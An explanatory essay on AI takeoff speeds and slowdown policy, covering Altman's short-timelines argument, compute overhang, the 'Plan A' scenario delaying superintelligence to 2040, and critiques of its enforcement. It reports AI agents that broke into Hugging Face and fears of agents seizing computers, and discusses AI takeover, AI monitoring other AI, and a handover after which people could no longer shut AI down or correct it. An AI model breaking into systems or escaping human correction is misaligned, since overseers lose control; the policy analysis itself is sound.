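Reaching human-level AI sooner might be one way to get a slow takeoff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued this in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023). He and many of his colleagues thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that human-level AI arrives soon but takes a long time to become superintelligence.

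Altman wanted to avoid a compute overhang, which is existing computing power that AI developers haven't yet used. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the World Wide Web as an example of a technology that spread fast because its ingredients were already in place. Many people had computers and modems before they had heard of the web.

Suppose governments banned large training runs for ten years while factories kept making chips, and the world's stock of chips grew a hundredfold. The first developer to train a model after the ban could use a hundred times as much computing power as anyone had used before, and its model might be far more capable than any earlier one. If developers had used each year's chips as they arrived, they would have made the same progress in small steps.

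The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the reasoning in full, although its two writers didn't work at OpenAI and weren't fully convinced by it. They thought companies would find it easier to agree on a slowdown while the leading developers were few and all Western. They also argued that a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems, governments tend to regulate things that already exist, and people learn to cope with AI by using it. It could therefore make sense to accept human-level AI a year earlier in exchange for a longer takeoff.

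A commenter under the post estimated what a six-month pause in AI research would gain and lose. If chips and software contribute equally to progress, the pause would delay stronger systems by only about three months, because chips would keep improving and developers would catch up faster afterwards. People would have six more months with today's systems but three fewer with the more dangerous later ones. That is a net loss if a month with the later systems is worth more than two months now, and another commenter thought it was worth ten.

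But developers can't simply choose a slow takeoff. Companies can make human-level AI arrive sooner, as a third commenter pointed out, but what happens next depends mostly on how easily AI can improve itself. If it can improve itself very quickly, hurrying leaves people without time they needed.

A fourth commenter compared two equally likely worlds. In the first, takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if they hurry and 1% if they wait. In the second, overhangs matter, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and waiting gives 3%. The result depends almost entirely on the guess that waiting hardly helps in the first world. If waiting gave people a 60% chance there, its average would rise to about 33%, above the 25% for hurrying.

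Events since 2023 have supported some of Altman's argument. Companies released gradually stronger models, and researchers learned things from them that they couldn't have learned earlier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for a slowdown now but argues that one made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. It compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

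The overhang is a bigger problem for the argument. Using up spare chips makes a sudden jump less likely only if companies don't rapidly add more. The post *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* appeared in early 2024, after reports that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars for chip production. Fortune reports that Anthropic alone has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

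Few of these chips will be idle, but as soon as AI can do the research, a company could move many of them from serving customers to running AI researchers, which could contribute to a sudden jump.

Coordination between developers hasn't become easy either. OpenAI paused alone in August 2026, and Chinese companies are now months behind American ones. *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* quotes a later essay in which Altman announced that "the takeoff has started". If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the world will get Altman's short timelines but a takeoff of less than a year.

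### A plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

Kokotajlo and his colleagues want governments to slow AI down directly. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published their *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The policy, which they call Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) described it in their announcement as the "least bad plan we currently know of".

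In the scenario, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. Under the crude rules of the first year, developers stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Chip makers and data centre owners declare their large purchases and sales, and each country sends inspectors to the other. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), investigators at first can't trace about 1% of the computing power sold. They find half of it with the help of satellite images, and governments offer cash and an amnesty to anyone who reveals the rest.

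Development restarts in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow progress whenever safety requires it. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, though customers' conversations stay private. Because the research is public, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. Governments try to keep progress reversible by relying on bigger data centres instead of cleverer software, since they can destroy a data centre but can't make people forget an idea.

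The deal relies on a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China builds its own in Canada, within American reach. If either country secretly races toward superintelligence, both are supposed to lose their new computing power.

By 2035, AI matches the top human experts in every field, and governments hold it at that level for about five years. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment inside guarded data centres, while AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them.

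In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains why it doesn't allow more time. Arms control agreements tend to collapse. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. A country that hid 1.5% of the world's chips might be able to build superintelligence in a little over a decade. Chips and software would also keep improving until a university could train a dangerous model on its own machines, and inspectors couldn't watch every university.

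### Jobs, income and the odds of success

Even with this slowdown, change would be faster than anything people have lived through. Hamamoto reports that the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032. AI and robots do about 20% of all work by value that year and about 85% by 2035.

Accounts of the effect on employment differ. Hamamoto puts the employment rate at 52% in 2033 and 17% in 2038. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo has only 8% of Americans still employed by 2036–37. At either 17% or 8%, most adults would live on something other than wages.

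The American government replaces their pay with a "citizen's dividend", which it funds by charging companies for permits to use chips and robots. In Hamamoto's account, the dividend starts at $45,000 per adult in 2032, reaches about $1 million by 2035 and guarantees everyone $10 million a year by 2040, after inflation. Alexander gives $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project is unsure of the exact numbers. Most goods would become very cheap, but land would become more expensive, so a million dollars might buy any number of robots but not a house by the sea.

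People elsewhere would get much smaller payments, starting at an average of $1,200 and rising to $9,000. The American dividend would grow from about 38 times as much to more than 100 times. Webull reports that the payments abroad would go to around 4 billion adults but exclude China, which would have its own AI boom. The AI Futures Project doesn't consider this fair and calls it a concession to politics.

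Lifland compared Plan A with the alternatives. He was "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but he was confident that Plan A was much better than the other plans here. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates:

| American policy from 2029 | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: slow down under a verified deal | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
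| Plan B: sabotage China's AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Regulate American companies and control exports | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan C: let the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| Plan D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Even Plan A would produce a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definition. Lifland estimates that under Plan A, avoiding an AI takeover is 30 percentage points more likely than reaching a great future, so people could slow down and survive but still do much worse than they might have. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and compares accepting that risk to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives.

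### Would people still direct events in 2040?

For most of the 2030s, people would have more control under Plan A than in a race. Outsiders could check how companies trained their models, no executive would have sole use of the best system, and governments could shut down data centres.

But citizens would have less influence over their governments, which would hardly need their work or taxes. Voters would depend on the dividend for their income and on AI advisers to understand what was going on. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to think a hundred times as fast as people, and society to change at some pace in between.

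In 2040 people give up much more. Alexander describes AI taking over the "sovereignty layer" of government while people keep the "policy layer". A president would still make day-to-day decisions, but the AI in charge of nuclear missiles would refuse if the president tried to launch them during a coup. Hamamoto says people hand over so many institutions and so much equipment that they could no longer shut AI down. Alexander also expects AI systems with different values to settle their conflicts through bargaining that people can't follow.

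After 2040, people would still choose policies, but they couldn't reverse the handover, even though reversibility is one of the plan's principles.

Alexander defends this by arguing that by then the main remaining dangers come from people, who might break the treaty or start a nuclear war, and that a fully aligned AI could stop them. Teslo's objection to a permanent handover applies here too, because an AI that can block a coup can also stop people from correcting the AI.

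People would also have to make this decision quickly. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and the handover comes two years later. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a round-up by Mowshowitz, reports that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan before publication, wants a slower handover, and that the plan's authors would prefer one too. Alexander adds that the AI systems needn't build superintelligence in 2040 and could take until 2100 if they thought it necessary, but after the handover they, rather than people, would be deciding how long to wait.

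### Could the deal hold?

Counting and inspecting chips may be the most achievable part of Plan A. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), found that countries could probably verify compliance with rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install monitoring hardware and build a shared data centre that both sides trusted to check sensitive information without revealing it. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion.

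*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that inspectors may be able to detect a violation, but can't give a new president or a newly confident China a reason to stay in the deal. The two sides would also have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying.

Davidson's objection takes up Altman's old worry. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), he points out that the plan holds software back while the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal broke down, an explosion that would once have taken a year could look like this:

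| When the deal breaks down | Growth in computing power | Speed-up | Length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | None | None | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100-fold | 25-fold | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000-fold | About 600-fold | About 14 hours |

A failed Plan A could therefore cause the fast takeoff it was meant to prevent. How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the plan. Failure would make things little worse if a race would almost certainly have ended in disaster anyway, but it could create a new danger if a shortage of computing power would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion.

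The threat to destroy data centres is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or leave both standing and join the race. With the data centres standing, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both countries fell back on the chips they had kept in storage, it would have about a tenth as much. To stop the United States from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the economy.

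Fear of retaliation could stop countries from enforcing the deal, just as it stops them from attacking with nuclear weapons. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would give AI control over a large part of the economy years before the planned handover.

He leans toward limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Software is more likely to leak to secret projects, and large models that reason in readable text are probably easier to make safe than small, clever ones. But governments could add more chips later, and would find it very hard to destroy chips that everyone had come to depend on.

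Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario's 2031 example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think it is safe, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. Countries might hesitate to give each other power over their economies if disputes are settled this way.

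The same critique warns about surveillance, since governments would have physical access to nearly everything people asked AI to do. Only about a millionth of the planned computing power would fully guarantee that nobody stored users' conversations. One of the plan's authors replied that every alternative except a complete shutdown would be worse for privacy, and that Plan A could still work if much more AI use were private. The author also thought that even a deal without formal procedures would be much better than no deal.

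Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects people working with AI on alignment to reach wrong answers and push ahead anyway. But he doesn't consider Plan A hopeless, because he thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut development down. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the scenario implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. If he is right, a slowdown on this scale would require large sacrifices to prevent very little harm.

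These objections make it doubtful that countries could keep the deal going until 2040, but they count less against its first steps. Counting chips and publishing safety research would be useful even if the deal lasted only three years, as long as governments didn't also let computing power grow a hundredfold in that time.

### Smaller steps toward a slower pace

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Several other proposals from 2026 could be part of that approach.

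Christiano would pause development until companies can keep their model weights and research secrets secure. A careful company would then have less reason to fear losing its lead through theft. The pause would also have a clear end, though companies might need years to protect themselves against a determined government. His proposal is hard to combine with Plan A, under which companies would publish the research that he wants them to protect.

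Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, weeks after his company had argued that it had no reason to pause. His reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6–12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

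His plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic has since begun to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

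In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's first essay. A limit that slowed every company equally would tend to keep the leader in front. This is a good reason for legislators rather than companies to write the limits, but it doesn't justify rejecting them.

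The draft SAFE AI Act would give that power to the government. According to the forum post on short timelines, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had already suggested capping the yearly growth of the most advanced AI.

Such a limit would be hard to enforce because capability is hard to measure. If regulators were as uncertain as METR was about Anthropic's pace, they couldn't tell whether a company was obeying a limit of twice the old rate.

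Regulators could measure computing power much more easily. Kokotajlo suggests, for example, that a rule might require companies to use 80% of theirs to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Better software would let them do more research with that 20%, so lawmakers would have to keep tightening the rule.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's proposal for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control. Taken literally, that would rule out the handover at the end of Plan A. But countries could sign a general promise of human oversight and still let officials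 approve whatever AI recommends.

### Reducing the pressure to replace people

Limiting the speed of AI development gives people more time, but an employer still saves money by replacing a clerk with cheaper AI. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose measures that would protect human influence however fast AI develops.

Governments could limit what AI can do by requiring that people make critical decisions and by restricting AI systems from owning property or taking part in certain markets. They could also tax income from AI to support people and pay for human work in important fields. A tax on AI could, for example, offset the social security contributions that employers pay only for people. The tax would have to rise as AI got cheaper, and a country that set it too high could lose business to one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think such measures need international agreement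 and would probably only delay the problem.

Other measures would help people keep up. Governments could make democratic decisions faster and more representative, and require AI systems to produce laws and scientific results that people can understand. People could also have AI delegates that negotiate for them at machine speed. For example, a landlord's AI might make thousands of small changes to a contract, more than any tenant would have time to read, and the tenant's delegate could challenge them. But the tenant would need to know that the delegate was acting in their interest, and be able to dismiss it if it wasn't.

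Kulveit and colleagues don't think these measures would be enough permanently. They want research into how a society of people, companies, governments and AI systems could keep serving human interests once it no longer needed human work. They don't claim to know the answer.
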